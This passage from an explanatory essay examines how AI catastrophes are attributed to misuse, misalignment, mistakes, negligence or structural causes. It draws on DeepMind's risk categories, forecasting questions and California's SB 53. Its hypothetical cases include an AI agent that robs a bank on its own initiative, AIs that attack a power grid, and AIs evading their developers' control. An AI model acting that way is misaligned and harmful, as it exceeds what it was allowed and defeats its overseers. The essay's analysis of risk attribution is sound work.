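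A harder reply to answer is that newcomers often assume warnings about AI catastrophe are about people who want to cause one, so we need some way to distinguish an AI that does what its makers wanted from one that doesn't. Krueger clarified that the main problem was treating accident and misuse as the only two options, not the words themselves.

Both sides can be right, because what the AI did is a separate question from how careful people were. A developer can be careless in releasing a system that robs banks on its own initiative, or in leaving out a safeguard that would have stopped a user from ordering a robbery. Recording negligence separately would answer Krueger's objection and keep the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

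Leaving negligence out can produce strange results. The user-written prediction market question *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI was merely a tool, as well as incidents whose operators knew the risks and ignored them. If a company released a system that its own tests showed might kill people, and a million people died as a result, those deaths would not count.

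### Structural causes

In a 2019 article, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that talk of accidents and misuse focuses on the last step before a harm. They wanted people to also consider structure, meaning the incentives and pressures that made that step likely.

Suppose ten companies each cut a month of safety testing because they fear that the others will release first, and one company's agent then robs a bank. If that company alone had tested for longer, it might have lost its customers to a competitor whose agent would have done the same, but a rule requiring all ten to test properly might have prevented the theft. Krueger considers most existential risk from AI structural in this sense and compares it to climate change.

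This approach risks making responsibility too diffuse. A reply to Krueger pointed out that "structural" sounds even more as if no particular person or organization did anything wrong. The ten companies were under pressure, but each still chose to cut its testing.

Structural causes are also hard to define precisely. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety report describes structural risks as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The second condition is a but-for test applied to one party at a time, and the grid case meets it.

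A catastrophe is structural only if the parties affected one another, as the ten companies did. This first part of the definition is essential because it excludes two unconnected attacks that happen to coincide.

### Countermeasures

DeepMind's report groups risks by the kind of mitigation they need, which makes sense for a company deciding what to build. It has three categories besides structural risk:

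- In misuse, a user instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes. The company can restrict access to dangerous capabilities and monitor how people use them.
- In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. The company can improve training and oversight, and limit what the system can do if those fail.
- In a mistake, the AI causes harm without realizing it. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and backup systems, can reduce this risk.

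Under these definitions, the theft in the bank case is misalignment only if the system knew that its developer would not want it. If the system thought the accounts were part of a simulation, the theft was a mistake. The break-ins may also have been mistakes in the Anthropic tests whose instructions described a simulation.

The countermeasures rule is ambiguous when one safeguard works against several sources. DeepMind recommends monitoring and access controls against both misuse and misalignment, so a theft that better monitoring would have stopped could be assigned to either. A stronger password on the grid's control equipment might have stopped both attackers, which suggests attributing the harm to poor security instead.

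Because the rule measures removal value, it also assigns the simultaneous attacks in the grid case to nothing.

### One cause or all of them

The main-cause rule gives each event a single label. This suits newspapers and summary tables, which often have room for only one cause, and it means the percentages add up to 100%.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models in November 2026 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and what the primary cause would most likely be. The models had to choose exactly one of four causes, although Kauk told them in the prompt that the causes "can interact". At their default settings, they chose rogue AI in 88% of answers, competition between AI developers or militaries in 10%, organizational failures in 1%, and malicious use in almost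 none.

Malicious use can score low even when the models give it substantial weight. Suppose every model estimates that rogue AI would be the main cause of six catastrophes in ten and malicious use the main cause of the other four. All of them will select rogue AI as the most likely cause, so malicious use will score 0%.

The four options also overlap. If criminals steal an AI from a careless company and release it without controls, and the AI then seeks power for itself, the event fits Kauk's examples of organizational failures, malicious use and rogue AI.

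How someone describes an incident can also affect which cause people choose as the main one, as it did when Carro and Lagnado described the AI in the bank case as two components. The description could similarly influence a coder who has to pick one cause for an incident database.

The every-cause rule is the best of the five for such a database. Nobody has to rank the causes, and readers who want a single label can still choose one. If the record contains only the main cause, nobody can recover the others. The database should also report how many events had each combination of causes, as with the ten catastrophes.

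The rule is also too broad, because even the bank's internet connection passes a causal test. Someone still has to decide in advance which kinds of cause are worth recording.

### Forecasting questions

A forecasting question needs attribution rules before anything happens, because someone must later decide whether the answer was yes. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI "will cause human extinction" or reduce the population below 5,000.

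The institute defined the causal part of a similar question more fully in a 2023 follow-up project. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues say that AI causes a catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believe it would not have occurred without developments in AI technology after 2022. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, was to supply the panel, with half the members working on global health and half on reducing long-term risks.

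This is a but-for test, with the technology of 2022 as its baseline. A clarification to another of the project's questions, about smaller disasters, gives examples. AI drones in the Ukraine war would not count, because similar violence could plausibly have happened without them. A terrorist who used AI to build a much more dangerous biological weapon would count, and so would an AI that caused harm autonomously. The test therefore covers both misuse and misalignment without separating them.

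It also works well for the grid case. With only the AI of 2022, probably neither attack would have happened, so the panel could say that AI caused the blackout. If human hackers had made one of the attacks without AI, the blackout would have happened anyway, and the panel would say that AI did not cause it.

On a panel of 20 researchers, at least 17 would have to agree that AI was the cause, so AI could fail to count as the cause even if 16 thought it was.

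One event could also count under two causes. If an AI error starts a nuclear war, the war would meet a but-for test for both recent AI and nuclear weapons, because it would not have happened if either were missing.

Rosenberg and colleagues avoided such overlaps in a survey about the next thousand years by wording several bad outcomes as mutually exclusive. They could then add up the probabilities, and the median totals were 30% for participants skeptical of AI risk and 40% for concerned ones. But the survey treated extinction caused intentionally by AI and extinction through misuse as separate outcomes. If an attacker ordered a local attack and the AI deliberately expanded it to kill everyone, forecasters would have to choose which outcome to count it under.

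The *Ragnarök Question Series* on the forecasting website Metaculus has a separate question for each cause of a global catastrophe, defined as the loss of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. One question asks whether such a catastrophe, if it occurs, will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". That phrase fits misalignment, but it is less clear whether an AI that obeys a terrorist has failed. It has done what its user wanted, though perhaps not what its developer wanted.

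An undated tally of the series gives these forecasts:

| Cause of the catastrophe, if one occurs | Probability |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 34% |
| Nuclear war | 30% |
| Biotechnology | 27% |
| Other risks | 21% |
| Natural pandemic | 11% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% |
| Nanotechnology | 3% |
| Sum | 132% |

Metaculus has also shown 25% for AI, which would reduce the sum to 123%. The six named causes alone would still total 102%, leaving no room for "other risks".

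The excess may simply mean that these forecasts are inconsistent, because different people answered different questions. The question about AI had 468 forecasters, the one about nanotechnology had 175, and the one about other risks had 30 when Metaculus listed it for a forecasting contest. If one group of people had made all the forecasts, the excess would suggest that they expected some catastrophes to have several causes.

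A sum above 100% can still be read as an expected number of events. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, added up its probabilities for various events that might precede an existential catastrophe. It interpreted the sum, about 1, as the expected number of events and considered the chance of at least one somewhat lower. If two events each have a 50% chance, the expected number is 1, but the chance of at least one is 75% if they are independent and only 50% if they always happen together. On this reading, 132% would mean an average of 1.32 causes per catastrophe.

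A question can also split an event between causes. *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?*, another user-written market, has separate options for AI, nuclear disasters, pandemics and others. If AI sets off one of the other listed disasters, the market resolves half to AI and half to whichever disaster does the most human harm. The shares add up to 100%, but the equal split is only a convention, like the equal weights in a Shapley share. The AI option covers both intentional and accidental harm, so the market would count the grid case as AI without distinguishing misuse from misalignment.

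### California's "materially contribute" standard

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, avoids choosing a single cause. It requires large AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to" a sufficiently large harm (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

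A contribution can be material without being the main or last cause. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* contrasts this standard with the narrower "probable consequence" wording that New York later removed from its RAISE Act.

But the incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- committing a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
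- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The first item covers misuse, and the last covers misalignment. The second depends on how closely a person was supervising, which doesn't separate misuse from misalignment. An AI that carries out a cyberattack alone might be following an order or acting on its own initiative.

The bank in the original story lost millions of dollars, far below the threshold. The table assumes that the theft was worth $2 billion, that the blackout killed more than 50 people, and that every AI involved was a frontier model.

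| Event | Did the model do one of the three things? | Did its deployment materially contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank case: Brown asks for money and goes shopping | Yes, unsupervised theft | Yes |
| Bank case: Brown orders the theft and directs each step | Probably not | Yes |
| Grid case: the attacker's AI at 2:00, with the attacker directing each step | Probably not | Probably |
| Grid case: the second AI at 2:00 | Yes, an unsupervised cyberattack | Probably |
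| Grid case: the second AI at 2:05 | Yes, an unsupervised cyberattack | No, unless it made the harm worse |

The second row shows a gap unrelated to causation. The definition covers someone who lets an AI carry out a $2 billion bank robbery unsupervised, but may not cover someone who carefully directs the AI through the same robbery. When a person closely directs the misuse, the law mainly covers weapons capable of mass casualties.

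The answer in the grid case is only probable because SB 53 doesn't define "materially contribute". Both simultaneous attacks would qualify under the NESS test, but neither would under the but-for test. The NESS test fits the wording better, since a contribution doesn't have to be indispensable.

The answer affects what developers must report. When a catastrophic risk materializes, the resulting harm counts as a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the grid attacker gave one order and left the first AI to carry it out unsupervised, the developers of both models might have to report the same blackout. Starting in January 2027, the office must publish anonymized, aggregated information about these incidents every year, and one blackout could appear as two incidents unless the office matches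 the two reports.
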